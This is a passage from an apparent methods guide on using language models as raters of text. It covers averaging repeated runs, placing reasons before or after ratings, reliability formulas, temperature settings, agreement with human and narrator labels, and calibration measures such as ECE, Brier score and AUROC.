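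These judges all explained their scores before giving them, yet averaging across runs still helped a great deal. This fits the formula above, because each run samples a new explanation, so the average includes variation that a single run misses. Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation company Composo AI, switched off extended reasoning, so their results don't show what happens when it is on.

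Two other 2026 studies did vary extended reasoning, though with right-or-wrong verdicts instead of ratings. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. More thinking raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and barely raised the strongest judge's. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models whether hardware code met its specification, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97.4% of the time whether extended thinking was on or off.

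Neither study compares the mean with the mode. After a long chain of reasoning, the distribution over the final digit is likely to be narrow, so its mean and mode will usually be close. For graded ratings from a reasoning model, averaging the scores from several complete runs therefore seems better than reading the probabilities of one final digit. If the probabilities are also available, the researcher can take the mean within each run and average those means.

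### Reason first or rating first

A reason can affect the rating only if the model writes it first, because the model then computes the rating from text that includes the reason. A reason written afterwards can only justify or contradict the rating already given.

An early experiment showed that the order of the score and the reasons could matter a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), with ten trials per prompt. One version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. A later GPT-4 version showed almost no difference (7.54 against 7.69). The gap also shrank for most models when the researchers removed special scoring rules from the prompt. They collected no human ratings, so we can't tell which order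 was more accurate.

Mahmud could measure accuracy because simulations had established which hardware designs were correct. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. A new prompt reversed the order and also told the models to trace the design's logic step by step. Three models that normally gave short answers improved by 11 to 16 percentage points, including GPT-4.1, which rose from 70% to 86%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

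Mahmud then tested the two changes separately. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without the instruction to trace the logic. Adding that instruction while leaving the verdict first tripled output length and lowered accuracy by a point. Tracing the logic helped only when it came before the verdict.

In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for instance, called a design correct, then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. All 15 verdicts were correct when the model gave its reason first. The same failure would be harder to spot in ratings, since an explanation rarely points to one exact number. Researchers who ask for the rating first can still check a sample of explanations for text that clearly supports a different part of the scale.

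For more subjective judgements, the evidence is mixed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had an open model, OLMo2-32B, rate text continuations from 0 to 2. The ratings agreed better with human annotations when the score came before the explanation, and asking for the score alone cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made judges less consistent in most tests, but consistency is a weaker standard than agreement with people.

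Mahmud's results fit the idea that explanations help with problems that need several steps and hurt with judgments based on impressions, but Wang and colleagues' results don't entirely. On RewardBench's reasoning items, Llama's accuracy using the mean was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without one. The extraction method probably explains part of the conflict, because a single explanation harms the mean more than the mode.

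In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, on 40 questions each. Correlations with human ratings were generally higher when a second prompt asked the models to justify each rating in one sentence. This doesn't show that asking for a rationale helps, because the models had already been adding justifications under the first prompt, and the second also told them to stay between 1 and 10. The improvement could come from the limit, the shorter format or both.

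The order of the output matters, not the order of the instructions. The "Score-then-Reason" prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale", but deliberately has it write the score first. Unless the model reasons in a hidden stage before answering, no rationale exists when it produces the score. If it does reason in a hidden stage, the visible rationale is a second text, written after the reasoning that led to the rating, wherever the prompt places it.

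To put the reason first in the sample prompt for the Reddit data, a researcher could replace its last line with this:

```
In one or two sentences, state what the post shows about the
narrator's belief. Then, on a separate last line, write only
one whole number from 1 to 9, or NOT MENTIONED.
```

Putting the score on a separate line matters because the explanation may contain other numbers. Lail and Markham's software read the last whole number in each reply and retried if the reply didn't end with a valid rating. A stricter design would settle the evidence before the model gives any score. The studies disagree about softer judgements, so it makes sense to try the explanation both before and after the score on a small set of posts with human labels.

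### How much ratings change between runs

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source on SummaC, and which of two conversations was better on MT-Bench. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy against human labels on SummaC, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

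| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items. On a third benchmark, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency.

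Majority voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but those differences are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. It is safer to conclude only that turning off sampling did not help.

Newer judges seem steadier, at least on right-or-wrong verdicts. When Mahmud drew five samples from each of three commercial models, 93 to 94% of items got five identical verdicts, and majority voting didn't improve accuracy. In *OSReward*, rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6 to 9% of verdicts. Ratings on a 9-point scale may be less consistent than these verdicts because there are more options to choose from.

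Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small, older OpenAI models rate each answer 50 times on a 1-to-10 scale. The reliability of a single score, measured as an intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an answer that got an 8 in one run could easily get a 9 in another.

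Reliability figures like these depend on the texts as well as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows this with a different coefficient. Even an error-free scorer would get only 0.52 on one set of responses. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which left little real variation to detect. About 55% of the variance in scores was between questions. With the same noise but four times as much variance between questions, that share would be about 83%. A researcher should therefore estimate reliability on texts like those in the study, and also report the spread between runs in scale points.

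### How many runs to average

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves reliability. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part, which differs between posts, and random noise, which differs between runs. Single-run reliability r is the stable part's share of the variance:

r = σ²(stable) / [σ²(stable) + σ²(noise)]

Averaging k independent runs leaves the stable part alone and divides the noise variance by k. Substituting σ²(noise)/k and rearranging gives

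rₖ = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With r = 0.60 and five runs, this is 3.0/3.4, or 0.88. The gains shrink quickly:

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A researcher can run 50 or 100 posts twice, estimate r from the agreement between the two sets of ratings, and then choose k. A target of 0.90 would take six runs here. If some runs return NOT MENTIONED, the researcher should report their share alongside the average of the numerical ratings.

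The formula raises the reliability estimate only slightly when a measurement is nearly all noise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) applied it to human ratings of occupations. Random halves of the raters' answers had a median correlation of 0.049, which the formula converted to a reliability of 0.093 for the full group. Reaching 0.80 would take nearly 80 times as many ratings as one half contained.

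The formula also assumes that the runs are interchangeable and their errors independent. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt come close to meeting these assumptions, but runs of different models do not, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's result for a panel of judges from several companies as an upper bound.

### What averaging leaves behind

The "stable part" in the Spearman–Brown formula is the model's long-run average for a post. If the model misreads the long-COVID narrator the same way every time, the misreading is included in the stable part and raises the reliability estimate. A reliability of 0.88 means a second average of five runs would correlate at about 0.88 with the first. It doesn't show that either average is close to what the narrator thought.

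*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on rating medical students' conversations with fictional patients. Most configurations of the two models agreed well with their own earlier ratings, with intraclass correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. Agreement with human raters was 0.41 to 0.57 for GPT-4o but below 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.45 between the two human raters. These figures are rough because there were only 21 students, but GPT-4o-mini was clearly much better at repeating its own ratings than at matching the humans' ratings.

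Using several models instead of one helps only as far as their errors differ. If m judges have errors with equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, this approaches σ²ρ, not zero. Liu and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.78 among their six judges. With that correlation, averaging all six would cut the error variance by about 19%, and averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would cut it by only 22%. The formula also leaves out any constant bias that the judges share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

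*OSReward* found the same pattern in verdicts. A majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool had the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

Repeating the question also doesn't remove differences in leniency between judges. In *GIM* (2026), five judges scored the same responses five times each. After averaging, the most lenient and the strictest judge still differed by 1.10 logits, enough to move a score of 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale to 0.75. Repetition can also leave scores clustered at the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 calls per solution for its gpt-oss judges, which used most of a 1-to-10 scale for mathematical solutions. Its Qwen3 judges gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, and rerunning them would mostly produce more 10s.

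Varying the prompt between runs can turn some of the biases it causes into noise. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested prompts that ask for ratings on several criteria at once and found that a criterion's rating depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. Identical reruns repeat this bias, but if the researcher rotates the order between runs, the effect varies and averaging the ratings can reduce it. Using several equivalent wordings can reduce bias from the wording in the same way, and it costs little extra when the researcher is repeating the question anyway. For the Reddit questionnaire, which has 24 questions, a separate call for each question would avoid the ordering problem altogether but cost more.

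### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to make ratings repeatable. Temperature T changes the probability of each rating as follows:

p_T(s) = p(s)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

For post A, the probability of a 3 rises from 0.40 at temperature 1 to about 0.52 at temperature 0.5, and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. At that limit the software returns the most likely rating every time, but the model's underlying probabilities have not changed. If the model writes a rationale before the rating, the software also picks the most likely token at each step of the rationale, so the researcher sees only one chain of reasoning and not the ratings that others would have produced.

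Even the repeatability is imperfect. In Lail and Markham's test at temperature 0, averaging eight runs still raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the runs can't all have been identical. Lail and Markham suspect small differences in the processors' floating-point arithmetic. When Yagubyan had the same two judges choose between pairs of answers, the share of choices that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining reversals may be due to the order of the answers, which the main experiment also randomised.

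At temperature 1, Lail and Markham's average of eight runs reached 81.5%, more than four points above the average at temperature 0, although single runs were about equally accurate at both settings. The variation between runs contained information that averaging could exploit. Temperature 0 is still reasonable when the budget allows only one run per post, but the resulting consistency is weak evidence about the judgement. Ten ratings of 7 for the long-COVID post at temperature 0 mainly show that the software can repeat a calculation. The same ten ratings at temperature 1, each after a freshly sampled reason and some after a reworded question, would be much better evidence that the model's rating is stable.

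## Comparing ratings and rationales with human judgement

A model can consistently rate the long-COVID post 7 and still be wrong, but a rating can only be wrong relative to some human answer. That answer could come from the narrator, one outside reader, or an average of readers who disagree. The same model can agree well with one of these and poorly with another.

### Choosing the reference label

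The narrator's own answer is closest to what the rating is meant to measure, but it may depend on things the post leaves out, such as a relative with long COVID, so no reader could match it every time. Comparing the model with an outside reader is fairer because both work from the same text, but one reader's answer also reflects personal habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. Averaging several readers' answers removes most of the effect of these habits but hides disagreement. If two readers give a 3 and two give a 9, the average is 6, which doesn't reflect any reader's view.

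Suppose each reader's rating equals the narrator's answer, plus an error b that all readers share, plus a personal deviation with variance v. The expected squared distance between the average of m readers and the narrator's answer is then

b² + v/m

Averaging human ratings, like averaging ratings from a panel of models, does not remove the errors the raters share. A model's ratings vary little at random when it runs at a low temperature, so it can do better than a typical single reader without understanding the post any better than people do as a group.

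### Readers' labels: the Reddit posts

Zhan and colleagues used two trained linguistics students as outside readers to rate 241 posts on the 24 questions. Each post took about half an hour, so both students rated only 40 posts, and just one student rated each of the other 201. The comparison below leaves out the three questions that the students mostly marked "not mentioned". FLAN-T5 is an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters.

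| | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.497 | 1.734 |
| GPT-3.5 with the labels | 0.388 | 1.694 |
| FLAN-T5 with the labels | 0.225 | 3.266 |
| Alpaca-7B with the labels | 0.081 | 2.353 |

GPT-3.5's ratings were slightly closer to the labels than the annotators' ratings were to each other, but it ranked the posts less accurately. The comparison is not exact, because the human figures come from the 40 posts that both annotators rated. On those posts, the models were compared with the average of the two annotators' ratings, which is easier to match than either annotator's ratings alone.

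The human correlation of 0.497 is also not the highest score a model could get. Treat the correlation r between the annotators like the single-run reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula. A model that recovered their shared reading of each post exactly would then correlate with one annotator at

√r = √0.497 ≈ 0.70

By this rough estimate, GPT-3.5 got a little over halfway to the ceiling. It also means that a model could beat the human figure without being superhuman, because two people's noise lowers each annotator's score but only one person's noise lowers the model's.

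Human agreement also varied between questions, which a single overall figure doesn't show. The annotators agreed well on how the narrator was coping, but poorly on loss, whether the narrator had expected the situation, and how much it mattered to the narrator's goals. A model's score of 0.388 would be disappointing on a coping question but might be close to the best achievable on loss.

### Narrators' labels: CAREBench

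*CAREBench* (May 2026) includes ratings by the people who experienced the events, which the Reddit data lack. A thousand people in Britain and the United States described a recent emotional event, and GPT-4o turned their answers into a short story for them to correct. They then answered five open questions, such as whether they had felt in control, and rated 22 statements, such as "I am responsible for this situation", on a five-point scale. For 500 of the stories, five outsiders answered the same questions and rated the same statements based only on the story.

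The error measure is a root mean square, normalised to the length of the scale:

error = √[(1/N) Σᵢ ((r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)/4)²]

r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ is the narrator's own, and 4 is the distance from 1 to 5. The table shows the error when the model saw only the story, the story with the narrator's answers to the open questions, or the story with answers written by a model.

| | Story only | With narrator's reasoning | With model-written reasoning |
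|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.338 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.343 | 0.376 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.371 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 predicted the narrators' ratings better than human observers did, and so did PsyLLM, a small model fine-tuned on synthetic counselling dialogues. This is an advance on GPT-3.5, but the human figure is for individual observers, and averaging several would reduce their error. The squared error is about 0.151 for a single observer and 0.127 for Claude. For an average of m observers it is b² + v/m, where b is the error they share and v is the variance between them. An average of five would therefore be more accurate than Claude if v were above 0.030. That is a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and observers seem likely to differ by more than that on questions this subjective.

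All of these errors are also large: Claude's 0.357 is about 1.4 scale points. If narrators' answers were spread evenly over the five options, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.354. This is a reasonable benchmark because the answers to most statements were fairly balanced, although the constant model would do worse if answers were bunched at both ends. An observer who uses the whole scale makes larger errors when wrong than one who stays near the midpoint. Without a correlation alongside the error, it is hard to tell how much of a model's lead comes from understanding rather than caution.

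In another experiment, *CAREBench* took cases where a narrator's and an observer's ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, and replaced the narrator's reasoning in the prompt with the observer's. Claude's and GPT-5.2's predictions mostly rose when the observer's rating was higher than the narrator's and fell when it was lower. PsyLLM responded more weakly, although it had the lowest error of all the models. A researcher who wants a model that reacts to the content of a particular text may therefore choose the wrong one by relying on average error.

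Results also varied by statement. GPT-5.2 was better than observers at predicting whether narrators held themselves responsible (0.341 against 0.389) but worse at predicting whether they held someone else responsible (0.451 against 0.402). Claude was better than observers at both. For a study of blame, these figures matter more than the average over all 22 statements.

The narrators' own reasoning helped, as one would expect, since it could contain facts missing from the story. Model-written reasoning adds no facts, and it raised the error of both leading models, though not above the observers' level. One likely cause is exaggeration. For example, a man described taking his wife to a doctor about pain dating from a traumatic birth six years earlier. They both cried, and they got a promising diagnosis. When asked whether things had gone as he expected, he said they pretty much had. Claude,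 writing as him, said that breaking down in tears had caught him off guard. A model rating his feelings from that text would start from a surprise he never reported. The experiment supplied the reasoning as input, which differs from asking for a reason and a rating in one reply, but the result is further evidence against assuming that more reasoning improves a judgement about feelings.

### When people disagree with each other

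Averaging a model's error treats differences between people as noise, but in some studies those differences are the finding. If half of readers think the long-COVID narrator blames circumstances and half don't, a model that always gives a rating of 7 misses that disagreement, which is an important fact about the post.

*CAREBench* tested whether a model's ratings vary between runs on the same statements that the five observers disagreed about. The test covered the four open models but not Claude or GPT-5.2. For each story, the researchers ranked the 22 statements by how much the ratings varied, once for the observers and once for the model. The rank correlation was 0.20 for Qwen 3.5-9B and between −0.06 and 0.09 for the others. Telling the model about each observer's age, background and personality made little difference. Supplying the observers' own reasoning helped somewhat, raising the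 correlation to 0.28 at best. So variation between runs, at least in small models, is a poor guide to which statements people disagree about.

Larger models have a related problem. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions without a consensus answer. In one story, Joe stops to help an injured person and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. The question is whether Joe caused his son's injury. From this set of stories, the paper used only those on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer.

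The models often chose "debatable" when they answered such questions directly and had that option. When they judged two written arguments for opposite answers, they usually picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Some of these verdicts may reflect the quality of the arguments, which another copy of the model had written. Still, the more decisive judges matched the distribution of human answers less well.

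The measure of fit was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a human distribution P and a model distribution Q, with M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₛ P(s) log₂[P(s)/M(s)] + ½ Σₛ Q(s) log₂[Q(s)/M(s)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose 60% of people say that Joe caused the injury. A judge that always says yes has a divergence of 0.24 from the human answers, while one that says yes half the time has a divergence of 0.007. But if the judges are scored against the majority answer, the first is always right and the second is right only half the time. Both measures are valid, but they reward different behaviour, so a researcher who needs to know how divided people are shouldn't choose a model by its agreement with the majority.

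A neutral answer also doesn't show how much readers disagree. "Debatable" could describe a 60–40 split or a 50–50 split, and a rating of 5 could mean moderate agreement among all readers or a sharp division between them. When disagreement matters, the study needs to collect several human ratings per text and report their spread next to the model's.

### How people rate the rationales

Zhan and colleagues also tested the explanations. Crowd workers judged whether each one was true to the post, relevant to the question, adequate to justify the rating, and useful. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

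| Author | Factual | Relevant | Justifies the rating | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

GPT-3.5's rationales were about as good as the annotators', and better on two criteria. Length may explain part of the advantage, since GPT-3.5's rationales were twice as long and restated more of the post. For the post about masks and migraines, GPT-3.5 and the annotator both gave a 1 for other people's control, but GPT-3.5 added a sentence about the narrator looking for suitable masks. Its rationale got 0.75 for factuality and the annotator's got 0.25, even though both had overlooked the school that was deciding the mask policy.

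A more serious limitation is that the crowd workers saw a model's rationale only where GPT-3.5, FLAN-T5 and Alpaca-7B had all come within one point of an annotator's rating, so their scores describe explanations of nearly correct ratings. The scores can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have explained a wrong rating just as persuasively, which is what someone relying on the rationale to catch errors needs to know. No post met the condition for the question about circumstances beyond anyone's control, so the crowd workers didn't judge GPT-3.5's explanation of its rating of 7 for the long-COVID post.

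A model can be good at either rating or explaining without being good at both. The rationales compared here from FLAN-T5 and Alpaca-7B all explained ratings that were nearly right, yet Alpaca's justified them far better. FLAN-T5 sometimes just repeated the number as its reason, as it did with a "1" for the long-COVID post. Over the whole dataset, however, FLAN-T5 ranked posts better than Alpaca, though its error was larger. Alpaca's correlation was only 0.081, which means its ratings barely distinguished one post from another.

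*CAREBench* used a better standard for its human check, because evaluators could compare each answer with what the narrator had written. In 100 stories, they judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's answers consistent with the narrator's, compared with 45% of the human observers' answers. But when they picked the single best answer, they chose the observer's 15.2% of the time, Claude's 14.9% and GPT-5.2's 12.1%. The models wrote fuller answers, which were more likely to overlap with some part of the narrator's, whereas the observers' brief answers were sometimes exactly right.

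These percentages are not very reliable, because the two evaluators agreed on only 62.5% of the consistency judgements and 22.2% of the choices of best answer, for which chance agreement would be 12.5%. People find it hard to say whether one account of a stranger's feelings matches another, and a high average score for a set of rationales can hide this difficulty. Studies that use human ratings of rationales should report how well the raters agreed.

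### Similar wording is weak evidence

Comparing the texts automatically avoids the cost of human raters. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this for 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. Seven models scored the emails from 0 to 6, with worked examples in the prompt, so the test was not zero-shot. The researchers turned each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely its direction matched that of one human rater's rationale, with 1 meaning the same direction. They measured agreement on scores with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones.

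| Model | Kappa with the rater | Similarity, same score | Similarity, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Hua and colleagues' results mostly don't support their conclusion that models which score like people also give similar rationales. GPT-4o agreed most with the rater on scores, but its rationales were no more similar to the rater's than those of Gemini 1.5, which agreed least. For six of the seven models, the rationales were slightly more similar to the rater's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, although each average covers fewer than 20 essays and one covers a single essay.

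The Reddit data suggest why. Much of the similarity between rationales comes from everyone discussing the same question in the same vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues compared two annotators' rationales for the same post and question with rationales for the same question about different posts. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rationales about the same post scored 0.357 and those about different posts scored 0.336. On two measures of shared wording, the rationales about different posts were more alike. "The narrator blames circumstances" and "the narrator does not blame circumstances" would also look similar, even though they justify opposite ratings.

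### Ratings and free text can diverge

A model's ratings may also match human judgement when its ordinary prose does not. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave 11 models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by making three months of national service compulsory. The models either rated the policy from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale.

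Four computer science students rated 20 of the scenarios. No model's scale ratings differed significantly from theirs, but nine models' free-text answers did. Llama 4 Maverick was 0.24 points more favourable to restrictions than the students on the scale and 0.85 points more favourable in free text. Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.14 points more favourable than the students on the scale but 0.60 points less favourable in free text.

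The contrast in significance between the scale and free-text results is less informative than it looks. Mistral Medium 3's gap of 0.39 on the scale was not significant, while its smaller gap of 0.28 in free text was. Each model wrote five free-text answers per scenario, which may have made those tests more sensitive. On the scale, all 11 models favoured restrictions more than the students did, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that a model's ratings matched the students'.

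The absolute sizes of the gaps are better evidence. They averaged 0.22 points on the scale and 0.44 in free text, so the format seems to matter. But the students never wrote free-text answers, and people might also sound more or less permissive in a paragraph than on a scale. The students were also an unreliable standard because they often disagreed with each other. They gave identical ratings in only 21% of comparisons, and their personal averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a wider range than the gap between any model and the group.

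Researchers should validate the format that their study will use. Agreement on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't show what a model will tell users in conversation, and the reverse is also true.

### What agreement establishes

High agreement with people on a suitable sample supports using the model's rating in place of another reader's, with a known average error, on similar texts rated with the same wording and scale. That may be all a researcher needs to label ten thousand more posts from the same forum. But it doesn't show that the model responds to the property being rated, because something else that usually accompanies that property could produce the same ratings.

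In earlier research, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words or even one letter. They then collected new ratings from people and several models, on a scale where negative numbers mean immoral and positive numbers mean moral.

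| Original and changed scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Stopping one's wife from leaving home / leaving earth | −3.00 / −0.06 | −3.98 / −3.67 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself / food for one's children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Breaking / taking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |

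In the first three cases, people changed their ratings by about three points, while GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its own. It had agreed with people about the original scenarios, but apparently by responding to their general appearance. The last row shows that it didn't ignore every change. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and current models may well notice these changes. But its correlation of 0.95 on familiar scenarios did not reveal the problem, and a high correlation for a newer model would not rule it out.

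Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a gap between models and people that appeared without any rewording. Five models and 867 people in two groups read about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They rated the doctor's moral character and several possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much ratings rose or fell when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, and compares the models with the smaller group of people.

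| | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostile motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Both people and the models rated the doctor who spoke up more favorably. The models also rated this doctor as kinder, whereas people rated the doctor as no kinder and somewhat more hostile. DeepSeek-V3's ratings match people's almost exactly on character but are far off on motive. Rescaling its ratings wouldn't fix this, because they reflect a different interpretation of what the act reveals.

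The correlation between human and model ratings of character would, on its own, have hidden all of this. With the smaller human sample, it was between 0.90 and 0.95 for every model, but it compared only four averages, one for each of the doctor's options. Llama missed one of the main contrasts in the experiment, rating the doctor's character 4.09 for staying silent and 4.08 for going to the newspaper, and its correlation was still 0.92.

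In *CAREBench*, the leading models were closer to the narrators than individual observers were. A study that used one observer per story as its standard would have marked some of those better predictions as errors. A disagreement between a model and a human label is therefore a reason to reread the text before deciding which is wrong.

The Reddit labels can't show what the long-COVID narrator thought, but both kinds of test would work on that post. A researcher could change one sentence so that the narrator blames people who refused to wear masks, then have several readers and the model rate both versions. Ratings for circumstances beyond anyone's control should fall, and ratings for other people's responsibility should rise. To pass, the model's ratings must change by about as much as the readers' do, which wouldn't happen if it gave every frightened post a 7.

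## Asking the model how confident it is

Suppose a researcher has compared a model with readers on a few hundred posts, and 80% of its ratings fell within one point of a reader's. The researcher can use that figure to estimate how many of the next ten thousand ratings will be wrong, but not which ones. If the model reports lower confidence for its wrong ratings, the researcher can send the low-confidence posts to people and keep the model's ratings for the rest.

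### Four ways to get a number

In the examples below, a rating of a Reddit post counts as right if it is within one point of the rating a careful reader would give.

The simplest procedure asks for the number together with the rating, by adding this to the end of the rating prompt:

```
On a separate line after the rating, write a whole number from
0 to 100: the probability, in per cent, that a careful human
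reader of this post would give a rating within one point of yours.
```

This costs a few extra tokens and works with any model, because it needs only text.

The researcher can also ask about the rating afterwards, in a separate call:

```
Below are a post, a question about it and a proposed rating.

POST
{post}

QUESTION AND SCALE
{question and scale}

PROPOSED RATING
{rating}

Would a careful human reader give a rating within one point of
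the proposed rating? Answer True or False.
```

The software then reads the probability of the token "True", which researchers call P(True). The call sends the whole post again, which roughly doubles the input cost, and it needs access to token probabilities. If the interface doesn't provide them, the researcher can ask for a percentage instead, as Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The prompt leaves out who proposed the rating because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own.

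Reading the model's confidence from the probability of the answer token takes no new prompt or extra call. In the earlier long-COVID post example, a 7 had a probability of 0.55 and an 8 had 0.30, so the model's confidence in a 7 is 0.55 for an exact match and at least 0.85 for a match within one point. This option is disappearing for commercial models. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that early interfaces returned token probabilities, but current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text. Written reasoning also inflates the measured confidence by narrowing the distribution over ratings.

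Finally, the researcher can run the rating prompt several more times and calculate the share of new ratings that fall within one point of the original. This needs only text output, but three extra runs add three calls per post and give a confidence score with only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). The score is also just a measure of the ratings' reliability.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

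Let qᵢ be the confidence in judgement i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N judgements into M bins by confidence, often ten, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of judgements in bin m. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

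Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

For both, lower is better. AUROC takes every pair of one right and one wrong judgement, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. With R right judgements, indexed by i, and W wrong ones, indexed by j, it is

AUROC = (1 / (R·W)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[qᵢ > qⱼ] + ½ · 1[qᵢ = qⱼ] )

A score of 1 means that every right judgement has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, the wrong judgements tend to have higher confidence than the right ones.

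Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Model A always reports 90% confidence. Model B reports 95% on 80 questions, of which it gets 76 right, and 70% on the other 20, of which it gets 14 right. Model C reports 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong.
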